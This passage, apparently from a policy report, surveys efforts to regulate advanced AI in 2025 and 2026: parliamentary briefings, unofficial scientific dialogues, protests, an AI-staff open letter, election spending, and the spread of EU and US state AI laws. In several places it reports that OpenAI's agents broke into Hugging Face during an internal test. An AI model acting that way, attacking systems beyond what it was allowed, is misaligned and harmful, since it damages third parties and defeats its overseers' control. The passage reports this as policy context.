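With roughly three people working on parliament, ControlAI gained about 94 signatories a year, twice Zero Hour's pace. Among MPs alone, though, it gained about 35 a year, well behind the People's Pledge, which started with a sympathetic press and 61 per cent public support. The Big Ask, the only campaign in the table that got the law it asked for, had some 200,000 people writing to their MPs, so briefings alone may not be enough to get a law passed.

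Signatories of the statement agree that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. They ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems" but do not ask for a ban, so a Labour MP could sign it by endorsing what the party had already promised.

ControlAI has since asked for more. In March 2026 it helped the Labour MP Alex Sobel propose an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. The government rejected the idea of a "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. In September Sobel introduced a bill that ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, with fines or prison for offenders. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that the bill would also oblige the government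 to seek a worldwide ban. More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to pursue an international agreement through Britain's presidency of the G20, according to Stan's *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, and bills without its backing rarely become law.

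ControlAI also advised on an American bill from Senator Bernie Sanders. That bill also has poor prospects, as Mynet's *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi* notes. Miotti says in the article that only international agreements, not national laws, can stop somebody from building superintelligence in another country.

ControlAI mostly briefs backbenchers, while the AI industry talks to ministers. By lgonza's count, government records from late 2024 to the end of 2025 show at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with the industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for technology, Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings, while everyone outside the industry had 28 in total. Meeting companies is part of a minister's job, and the records do not show who persuaded whom. But they suggest that a backbencher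 convinced by ControlAI will be arguing with ministers who have heard far more from the industry.

In late November Burnham made AI the main goal of Britain's G20 year, which is close to part of what the 70 parliamentarians had requested. ControlAI might reasonably claim some of the credit, but so might many others. The announcement also followed the AI Security Institute's warning, and Associated Press reported that attackers had used AI tools against the Department for Work and Pensions the week before the announcement. Burnham had also spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to International Business Times UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. The four safeguards he proposed include independent assessment and incident reports from developers, but not a ban.

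Outsiders can also give evidence to a parliamentary committee, which leaves a much better record than a private memo. In November a House of Commons committee that had heard from former employees of AI companies, among others, called for an AI safety bill and an international convention. It also wants a regulator that could pause high-risk training, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026), lists the witnesses and the published written evidence, so anyone can compare what the witnesses asked for with what the MPs recommended.

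### Ignorance or resistance?

Gabriel Alfour, who originated the Direct Institutional Plan, thinks most politicians have never heard that superintelligence might kill everyone. A campaigner has to get their attention, inform them, persuade them and then find something they can do. In his experience persuasion is the easiest part, because politicians already want people to stay alive.

Alfour says experts warned ControlAI against talking about extinction. They thought the subject was outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas a politician can discuss without seeming strange, and recommended starting with current issues. By early 2026, 112 legislators had signed, which he takes as proof that the experts were wrong. He attributes such advice to what he calls "the Spectre", a pattern in which funders, researchers and think tanks always find some respectable project that spares them from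 telling officials about extinction. He also thinks it is dishonest for advisers who believe in the risk to hide it from the people they advise, whether or not the tactic works.

One critic was unimpressed, counting only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the 112 signatories. He looked up five of the 35 at random and found one who had spoken about the dangers of superintelligence. The others had talked about matters such as deepfakes or, as far as he could find, had said nothing about AI. Alfour replied that he had set out to show that the warnings about the Overton window were mistaken, and he did show that, at least for Britain. But he also accuses people who test models or work on more modest policies of avoiding the problem, and 112 signatures are weak evidence that their work achieves less than his.

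Another critic distinguished signing a vague statement from passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. Information might be enough to get a signature, but a law would require politicians to accept the underlying worldview and defend it against opponents. The events of September fit this criticism fairly well. Alfour answers that ControlAI wants a series of public commitments, each harder than the last, and that signing a statement is an early one.

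CeSIA's co-founder objects that campaigners who insist on a moratorium can neglect more modest requests, such as compulsory incident reports, that might pass. The co-founder measures success by how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour thinks this mostly measures how well an adviser has adapted to officials, because officials copy language they already find acceptable. An adviser might reply that adapting to officials is the point of the job, because they will not put any other language into a document this year.

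Both may be right about the people they deal with. Many British MPs probably had not heard of superintelligence in early 2025, and a blunt briefing risked little when there were hundreds of other MPs left to meet. Washington was different by then, if Leicht is right that politicians there no longer felt they needed experts to explain AI. Since then, far more politicians have learned about AI risk from the attack on Hugging Face than any campaign could have reached. If ignorance was the main obstacle, we would expect governments to act quickly now. If they do not, the drawbacks of acting were probably the larger obstacle.

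### Experiments on officials

Economists have tested whether evidence changes what officials do, though not on anything like AI. In *How Research Affects Policy* (2021), Jonas Hjort, Diana Moreira, Gautam Rao and Juan Francisco Santini report two experiments covering 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. In one, mayors and other local officials were willing to pay to learn the results of policy evaluations, valued studies with larger samples more, and changed their beliefs after seeing the results.

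The other experiment measured whether mayors acted on research. The researchers invited a random selection of mayors to a short session on evidence that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. More than a year later, they checked which municipalities were sending such letters. Learning about the research raised the probability that a municipality did so by 10 percentage points, an increase of about a third. This supports Alfour's view that some officials fail to act simply because nobody has given them the relevant information.

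In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (2024), Stefano DellaVigna, Woojin Kim and Elizabeth Linos followed 30 American cities that had together run 73 randomised trials of small changes to their communications with residents, such as rewording a letter. The cities adopted the tested change in only 27 per cent of cases, even though they had asked for the evidence and helped to produce it.

Adoption depended most on whether the city already sent the letter or message in question, and surprisingly little on the strength of the evidence. Cities adopted 67 per cent of changes to an existing communication but only 12 per cent of those that required a new one. The researchers' main explanation is inertia, since a city that has improved a form it sends every year will probably send the improved version next year. CeSIA's work on the Hiroshima questions follows the same logic, because the list already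 existed. Sobel's shutdown amendment also used an existing bill, but the government rejected the amendment.

Because of that difference, these results may not apply to an AI treaty. A reminder letter costs almost nothing and brings in money, and no industry lobbies against it. The mayor can send it without asking anyone. An MP who accepts everything in a ControlAI briefing still needs ministers to agree, and the ministers need agreement from the US and Chinese governments.

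The evidence also differs. The Brazilian mayors heard about trials in which researchers had counted the tax payments, but nobody can run a trial of a treaty on superintelligence, and experts disagree about how likely the disaster is. A government that acts on a mistaken warning could give up a great deal of money and power, whereas a mayor who sends a useless letter loses only the postage. The 10-point effect in Brazil cannot be used to estimate how large the effect would be on a question like this.

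### Unofficial talks between rivals

Historical cases are better evidence for advice on dangerous technologies, though they are few and hard to interpret. The best-known case is the Pugwash conferences, named after the Canadian village where 22 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957 to discuss nuclear weapons.

In the early 1960s the United States wanted inspections on Soviet territory to check whether suspicious tremors were earthquakes or underground nuclear tests. The Soviet government regarded inspectors as spies. At a Pugwash meeting in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, which they called "black boxes". That December, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering to accept three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

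An idea had gone from an unofficial meeting to a Soviet leader's letter in about three months. But the Americans wanted at least eight inspections, and neither side compromised enough to reach agreement. The 1963 treaty banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground. The scientists had narrowed the technical disagreement but had not settled how much access each government would allow.

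Pugwash may have done more for the 1972 treaty that limited defences against missiles. From 1964, American scientists argued at Pugwash and related meetings that such defences would push the other side to build more missiles. Soviet leaders found this hard to accept, and Premier Alexei Kosygin rejected the argument when the American defence secretary made it in 1967, but Moscow signed the treaty five years later. In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista gives the scientists' contacts much of the credit for the change. Missile defence was also expensive and technically difficult, which gave both governments reasons to give it up, and satellites let each side check on the other.

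*International AI safety dialogues* (Guest, Aird and Heide, 2023) draws on such cases to advise organisers of talks on AI. In Track II dialogue, participants may have close contacts in government but speak only for themselves. The paper recommends that organisers keep secret who said what, choose a fairly neutral place such as Singapore or Switzerland, and steer participants towards shared technical questions and away from bargaining. Publishing a summary afterwards can also help. If each side learns that the other's experts are worried, it has less reason to assume that the other would not reciprocate its caution. In the assurance game, that could raise p, the probability that the rival holds back, although a scientist's private fear is much weaker evidence than a government's conduct.

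Soviet participants at Pugwash were closer to their government than the Americans were to theirs, and Guest and colleagues expect the same of Chinese participants today. This closeness can help a message reach the Chinese government, but it also limits what participants can say and makes it harder to tell a personal view from an official one.

The talks can also do harm. Participants may exchange ideas that speed up AI development, or come home more interested in competing. Officials may see them as amateurs conducting foreign policy without permission. An American researcher whom colleagues accuse of helping China could lose the influence that made the trip worthwhile.

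The International Dialogues on AI Safety most closely resemble Pugwash. Yoshua Bengio, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others began them in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants from China and the West proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval, or autonomously carry out a cyberattack that causes serious financial loss or comparable harm. At later meetings in Venice and Shanghai, they called for emergency planning between countries, research on verification, and assurances from developers that their systems would stay under human control.

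The red line on cyberattacks anticipated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026, although it is debatable whether the attack caused enough damage to cross that line. The statement was not binding, and the scientists deserve little credit for Xi Jinping's language on human control, because it resembles the Chinese principles of 2019.

There is a slightly stronger case that unofficial talks contributed to the 2024 promise that humans would keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University had been bringing American and Chinese experts together to discuss military AI since 2019. But officials had their own reasons to want such an undemanding promise.

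The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing could give these experts a task more like the black boxes. Scientists from both countries could propose a definition of an incident and work out which computer logs would show that an attack was accidental without exposing a company's secrets. Each government would still have to decide how much of that evidence to hand over.

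## Public campaigns and pressure from AI company staff

PauseAI is a protest group that wants governments to halt work on the most powerful AI systems. A member of the European Parliament told the group that she agreed with it but could not act without public support. Another briefing would not have helped, because she was already convinced. Public campaigns are meant for politicians in her position, who need to know that voters will support them if they act.

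A campaign first has to get attention, perhaps with a march or an open letter. Some voters may then come to care enough about the issue for it to affect their vote, which political scientists call salience. Legislators notice and press ministers, who may eventually change what they ask of other governments or will accept from them. Many campaigns fail at this last step, because politicians can often satisfy voters with domestic measures. For example, a family worried about its electricity bill may want the council to turn down a data centre, which requires no international negotiation.

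Staff at AI companies can exert pressure without first building public support. They know what the systems do, their employers would struggle to replace them, and a minister may read their letter even if the public is unaware of it.

### Landmines and nuclear weapons

Six non-governmental organisations founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, the usual model for such campaigns, in October 1992. Anti-personnel mines kill farmers and children for decades after a war, so survivors and the surgeons who had treated them could testify for the campaign. Governments first took the matter to the usual forum, a UN conference on conventional weapons. The conference works by consensus, so any state could block a ban, and in May 1996 it produced only new restrictions.

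Canada then invited sympathetic governments to Ottawa. When the meeting closed in October 1996, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates by asking them to return by the end of the following year to sign a complete ban on anti-personnel landmines. Negotiators met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States wanted an exception for the Korean peninsula, among other changes, and dropped out when the others refused. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty.

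The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the mine ban treaty, but it still achieved a good deal. Its members destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and even the United States hardly used the mines after 1991. Recorded casualties fell from about 9,000 in 1999 to fewer than 4,000 in 2013, but have since risen again, largely because of new wars.

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice in 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty, and their withdrawals took effect between December 2025 and February 2026. All five border Russia, which has laid mines across much of Ukraine. Ukraine announced in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension. These countries had agreed to give up landmines even though Russia had not, and they abandoned that commitment once they seriously feared an attack.

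The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons used the same method. Friendly governments took its proposal to the UN General Assembly, where no state has a veto, and 122 states voted in July 2017 for a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect in January 2021, but none of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all nine are modernising their arsenals. Supporters hope the treaty will stigmatise the weapons, and some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in the companies that make them.

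The landmine treaty did better than the nuclear treaty mainly because its members could benefit from their own actions. A country that cleared its minefields made its farmers safer, whatever the United States did. A country without nuclear weapons gives up nothing by banning them and remains within range of other countries' weapons. An AI ban without the United States and China would resemble the nuclear treaty, because the most dangerous work would continue. Canada and Norway, which led the effort on landmines, have signed the Call for Control, so they could lead a similar effort on AI. The Netherlands, home of the chipmaking equipment company ASML, has signed it too. A coalition that could withhold chipmaking machines would have some leverage over states that stayed out, which neither earlier campaign had, although the Call includes no such measure.

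Campaigners can try to change the position of the American or Chinese government. China does not tolerate independent campaigns of this sort, so nearly all the pressure falls on Washington. If that pressure worked, Beijing would have more reason to expect American restraint, but it might also decide to wait and benefit from that restraint without offering any in return.

### Statements and street protests

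In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The laboratories did not pause. According to TIME, some progressives in AI complained that talk of an apocalypse distracted from the harm companies were already doing.

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It was meant to help experts voice this fear and see how many others shared it. The statement called for no specific action, which helps explain why the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed it.

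They did not sign the much more demanding statement that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published in 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The Daily Beast's *Godfathers of AI warn superintelligence could trigger human extinction* listed Yoshua Bengio, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon among the first signatories. More than 130,000 people have now signed.

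Also in 2025, more than 200 prominent people signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which CeSIA helped organise. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, a deadline governments look certain to miss.

PauseAI, which has spent only about $600,000 since it started in 2023, tries to build a group of voters who care about AI risk. In June 2025 it protested outside Google DeepMind's London office over the company's delay in publishing safety information about a new model. It has had some success with legislators. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed its letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a promise made at the Seoul summit. Stop AI, a smaller American group, blocks the entrances to OpenAI's offices, and police have arrested some of its members.

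Climate campaigners have also struggled to get people to think about something frightening and remote. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* attributes part of their success to linking long-term risk with immediate harms such as traffic pollution. AI campaigners are trying something similar. The Future of Life Institute's Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026 centres on the replacement of workers and the concentration of power. This should attract more people, but many of them will want something other than a treaty.

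### The letter from company staff

AI company employees had protested before 2026, in much smaller numbers. In 2024, eleven current and former employees of OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind wrote that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that they gave few details.

"Pacing the Frontier" appeared on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reported 1,134 signatures that day, and Willison later counted 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

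*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) says that society may need the option to buy time, but that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asks the US government to back international work on technical and governance tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", but leaves open whether anyone should use them to slow down. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan (2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*) that they did not want a pause.

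Support varied a lot between companies. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by thezvi, reproduces an early count of 546 signatures from Anthropic, or 9.8 per cent of its staff, compared with 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and DeepMind. These percentages are based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. Hardly anyone from Elon Musk's xAI seems to have signed. Most employees of these companies did not sign, though an unusual number of their senior scientists did.

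Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter. OpenAI said that AI might at some point accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it. These endorsements make the letter harder to ignore, but employees whose chief executive has signed alongside them are hardly confronting their employer. They are lobbying Washington together, partly because rivals that agreed to slow down could break competition law. A sceptical official will also remember that rules can protect companies already in the lead. Releasing model weights makes pacing harder, because nobody can slow down a model whose weights are already public. The Next Web pointed out that the same laboratories had championed openness only days earlier, though Willison notes that Anthropic had not signed that appeal.

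Nate Soares of MIRI thinks the letter was too gentle. He suspects that readers will take "emerging risks" to mean incidents like the break-in at Hugging Face, whereas many signatories also have the end of humanity in mind. thezvi agrees that the wording is ambiguous but thinks this was the right choice, because a blunter letter would have had fewer and less senior signatories. The disagreement is about what the letter was for. The vague wording worked well if officials mainly needed to learn that people inside the companies are worried, but it works less well as an instruction to negotiators, who would need to know which risk to prevent.

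The companies moved first. Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", Axios reported. In September, Amodei published an essay calling for such pacing. Trump dismissed efforts to limit the technology as a "conspiracy", according to Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*. At the UN in September and the APEC summit in November, he opposed any global mechanism, which suggests that the letter has not changed the American position abroad.

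### What voters support and what they vote on

Americans are wary of AI, and data centres have become an election issue. The first poll in the table was released with the 2025 superintelligence statement, so its sponsor had an interest in the answer. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes the second poll. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* and Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* report the results of NBC News's November exit poll.

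| Question | Who answered, and when | Result | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 2,000 US adults, autumn 2025 | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never | Support |
| Do you oppose data centres in your community? | 1,000 US adults, August 2026 | 65% did | Support |
| Will AI help or harm society more? | US voters, November 2026 | Two-thirds said harm | Support |
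| How much did data centres matter to your vote for Congress? | US voters, November 2026 | 23% said they were crucial, 33% a major factor | Priority |

The last row is weaker evidence of salience than it looks, because a voter could call several issues crucial. Nazzaro and Frazin report that voters were more concerned about the economy, fuel prices, corruption and the state of democracy.

The August survey also asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words. Twenty-eight per cent mentioned the environment, 15 per cent their quality of life and 10 per cent their utility bills. Only 13 per cent expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. In November, according to Talking Points Memo, voters approved 40 of 41 ballot measures limiting data centres. A politician could fully address the concerns of most of these opponents with cheaper electricity and stricter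 planning rules, without mentioning loss of control or China.

### Money in the November elections

Two networks of political committees spent heavily on AI in the November 2026 congressional elections. Public First wants stricter oversight, and half the donations to its main committee came from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Leading the Future wants light federal rules. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. NDTV Profit reports the results.

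| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spent | More than $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48, with two races still undecided |

Leading the Future has a better record than Public First, but it backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway. The two networks fought most directly over Alex Bores, the architect of New York's AI law, who ran in a Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, about 13 times what PauseAI had ever spent. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him. However, Manny Rutinel and Scott Wiener, who wrote major AI laws in Colorado and California, both won seats in the House of Representatives with Public First's help.

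The money also did not reliably buy agreement. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that the group's donors oppose. The networks put $50.7 million into primaries and very little into contested general elections, according to an analysis by The Intercept summarised in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

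Company staff achieved a more definite result without having to persuade voters. After Bores lost, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future, an amount about 40 times PauseAI's total spending.

Democrats won the House and promised to act against the technology companies. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, quote one leading progressive who wants to protect jobs, freedom and lives from "AI billionaires", and a senator who promises many subpoenas. This could lead to hearings and perhaps a domestic law, although a law would need 60 votes in the Senate and the president could still veto it. Trump will run American diplomacy until January 2029, and Congress cannot make him negotiate. For international action, the elections probably matter most for what the candidates to succeed him learn from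 them.

### Polarisation and lost access

An AI treaty would need the support of two-thirds of the US Senate, so it would almost certainly need votes from both parties. If campaigners turn AI into a Democratic cause, they could lose the Republican votes needed to approve a treaty, even if they win elections.

Voters are less sharply divided than their leaders. In the August survey, 76 per cent of Democrats and 52 per cent of Republicans opposed local data centres. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also found that most Republicans opposed having a new one nearby, though they still voted mainly for Republicans. In September, House members from both parties asked the chamber's leaders to respond to recent "warning shots" before a catastrophe, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* (2026). But the Speaker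 belongs to the president's party and, Mediafax reported, largely deferred to the White House.

Some opponents now treat everyone who wants restraint as one group. Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, a hostile newsletter article, accuses Amodei of trying to create an AI cartel and says "doomers" want a United Nations for AI. Moderates who ask only for incident reports can expect the same accusation.

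Leicht, in *The Flood*, worries that campaign money makes this worse. He says the Bores race taught politicians that taking a position on AI could lead to millions of dollars in advertisements against them, and that congressional leaders have encouraged members to avoid the subject. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a federal law with Republican Jay Obernolte that would have strengthened safety rules for the most advanced AI but overridden many state laws. A safety group connected to Public First ran advertisements against her that linked the override to murders and school shootings. Leicht, who admits he liked the draft, thinks other legislators will learn not to offer compromises.

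The group's leaders based their strategy on a reasonable expectation that public concern would grow and a better deal would become available. The November results suggest that they were right about public concern. But if campaigners attack a legislator over one imperfect bill, that legislator may not talk to them about the next one. Leicht would prefer many separate groups, some conservative and some progressive, so that opponents could not easily attack them all at once.

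### Do radical groups help moderate ones?

Some activists argue the opposite, that radicals make moderates look reasonable. Sociologists call this a positive radical flank effect. *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) tested it in two online experiments with 2,772 people.

In the climate experiment, participants first read about a group that either held peaceful marches or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones at employees' cars. Everyone then read the same description of a second, moderate group. Average support for the moderate group was 69.3 among people who had read about peaceful marches and 73.2 among those who had read about property damage and stone-throwing. Willingness to act for the moderate group was also higher after reading about the destructive group, at 53.1 compared with 48.9.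 In an experiment on animal rights, which used a different scale, support was 5.25 compared with 5.01. The difference in support was small in both experiments, at about one-seventh of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how much people's answers vary.

In the animal rights experiment, radical tactics reduced support for the group that used them from 3.94 to 2.99, a drop about four times as large as the moderates' gain.

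Only tactics had this effect. The researchers also varied how much the first group demanded, for example an end to fossil fuels within a year instead of over 15 years, but this made no significant difference to support for the moderates. If the same holds for AI, a call to ban superintelligence will not make a modest proposal look more attractive just by being more extreme, but Stop AI's blockades might. However, groups that use radical tactics usually also have radical demands, and the moderates gained less when the first group had both, 2.6 points instead of 5.1 in the climate experiment and almost nothing in the other. These differences could be due to chance.

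Simpson and colleagues concede that their design favours a positive result, because participants compared the two groups within minutes. Outside the laboratory, opponents can persuade the public that radicals and moderates are the same people, as Dossier tries to do. Later experiments gave mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues found in *The Radical Flank* that a violent flank raised support for moderates in a study of 485 people about a British university's catering. In a second study, of 455 people and an American movement against fracking, it only lowered support for the radicals. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes experiments with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme protests damaged the activists' image but did not reduce support for climate action.

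After the British group Just Stop Oil blocked London's M25 motorway in November 2022, support for the moderate group Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3 to 52.9 per cent, though other events in those weeks could explain part of the rise. People who already had little sympathy for moderate groups tended to become less supportive of climate policy as they heard more about the protest. Similar polarisation would hurt an AI treaty in the Senate.

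These researchers all measured public opinion. None tested whether ministers keep meeting moderate advisers after radicals blockade a laboratory, or whether the laboratory's staff remain willing to sign further letters.

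## Rules that spread without a treaty

The New York AI law that Alex Bores designed takes effect on 1 January 2027, and much of its final text comes from California. Rules can spread between jurisdictions like this without a treaty. A large market's law may change products sold elsewhere, or other legislators may copy it. Technical bodies in several countries may settle on the same tests, and companies may match one another's promises. If these processes go far enough, developers in many countries will follow similar rules even though their governments never agreed on any.

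### Ostrom's polycentric governance

The hope that rules can spread without a treaty draws on the theory of Elinor Ostrom, an American political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics. She studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems, where many economists expected people to take too much unless a government or private owner stopped them. She found groups that had kept their own rules for generations. Members watched one another and punished first offences lightly and repeat offences more heavily.

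Ostrom and her colleagues used the term polycentric governance for a system with many decision-making centres, each free to make rules while taking account of the others. The centres can be towns and companies as well as states, so the idea is broader than a regime complex of international bodies. In 2009 Ostrom applied it to climate change, arguing that cities, companies and regions could cut emissions, learn what worked and build trust before governments agreed on a global treaty. She also warned that polluters might move to places with weaker rules and that some people would leave the cuts to others.

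Frontier AI developers are few and follow each other's releases closely, but they cannot see each other's training runs the way fishermen who share a harbour can see each other's catch.

Partial cooperation also works less reliably for AI. Suppose five developers each have a 2 per cent chance per year of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.98^5, or about 9.6 per cent. If four of them adopt a rule that halves their own risk, the total falls to about 5.9 per cent, even though the fifth ignores the rule. But if the fifth rushes to overtake its cautious rivals and its own risk rises to 6 per cent, the total goes back up to about 9.7 per cent. A rule that spreads to most developers is valuable only if the rest do not speed up much in response.

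### The Brussels effect

The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined the term "Brussels effect" for the European Union's power to set rules that people follow far beyond Europe. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) distinguishes a de facto effect, in which companies sell EU-compliant products in other countries because it suits them, from a de jure effect, in which other governments adopt similar laws.

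They list five conditions that make the de facto effect more likely:

1. The market is large, and the companies that serve it also sell elsewhere.
2. Its rules are stricter than other countries' in at least some respects.
3. Its regulators are competent enough to write workable rules and enforce them.
4. Customers keep buying even if the rules make the product dearer or slightly worse.
5. Making separate versions for different markets is expensive.

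Some invented figures show how these conditions interact. A developer earns €20 billion in Europe and €80 billion elsewhere, and complying with the European rules costs €3 billion. Selling the compliant version elsewhere would lose €4 billion in revenue because it lacks some features that customers want, while maintaining a second version would cost €6 billion. The developer keeps 20 − 3 + 80 − 4 = €93 billion with one version, €91 billion with two, and €80 billion if it leaves Europe. It therefore sells the compliant version everywhere. If a second version cost only €2 billion, the developer would keep €95 billion by making two, and the European rules would not affect the version sold elsewhere. If it earned only €2 billion in Europe, it would leave, because compliance would cost more than it earned there.

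Frontier models satisfy the fifth condition well. Developers don't want to train a separate model for Europe, and when they test a model or protect its weights to satisfy European regulators, that work also covers customers elsewhere. However, a developer can release the model later in Europe or not at all, as Meta did with some of its models in 2024. Polyakova, in *How — and who — should govern AI?*, argues that the EU's focus on risk has discouraged American companies from offering their technology there.

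The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Every developer of such a model must document it, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, secure it and report serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed a voluntary code on how to comply. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

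That is some evidence of a Brussels effect, but these companies had already published safety policies, so it is hard to tell how much difference the law made. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the de facto effect was especially likely for some "high-risk" products, such as medical devices. The EU has postponed the duties on high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, so nobody can test that prediction yet.

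Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact* predicts that the act will influence AI systems and laws abroad but probably won't set worldwide standards. *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), from the American technology think tank ITIF, calls the export of EU digital rules "regulatory imperialism" and argues that it raises costs for companies in poorer countries. Those countries have no vote on EU rules, whereas they can negotiate a treaty before it binds them.

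### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel used the term "California effect" to describe how California's strict rules on car exhaust spread to other states and pushed carmakers towards cleaner cars. The state had a huge car market, and federal law let other states adopt its standards. California has influence over AI both because of its market and because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters there. Leaving the state would be much harder for them than it would be for a foreign company to stop selling in Europe.

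Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 and described it as a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois followed. The table compares the duties on large developers, which the state laws define as those with annual revenue above $500 million. The European column covers models that pose systemic risk.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
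|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
| Starts | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; safety framework and audits from 2028 |
| Main duty | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks | Publish a safety framework and follow it | The same | The same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | "Without undue delay" | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
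| Yearly independent audit of compliance | No | No | No | Yes |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is greater | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million in Europe, compared with a maximum of $1 million in California. The state laws may still matter to such a company, because a public lawsuit over safety could cost it far more than the state fine.

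The state laws also cover developers' internal use of their models, which rules on products can easily miss because a developer could use a powerful model for its own research and never sell it. Internal use can still do harm, as it did when agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face. All three states require large developers to assess the risks of internal use and to send officials summaries of those assessments, normally every three months.

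### Did the later laws copy the earlier ones?

California, New York and Illinois use similar language in their AI safety legislation, often word for word. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the Californian law, which defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, engaging in unsupervised conduct such as a cyberattack, or escaping control. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. All three also list the same ten subjects for a developer's safety framework, in the same order.

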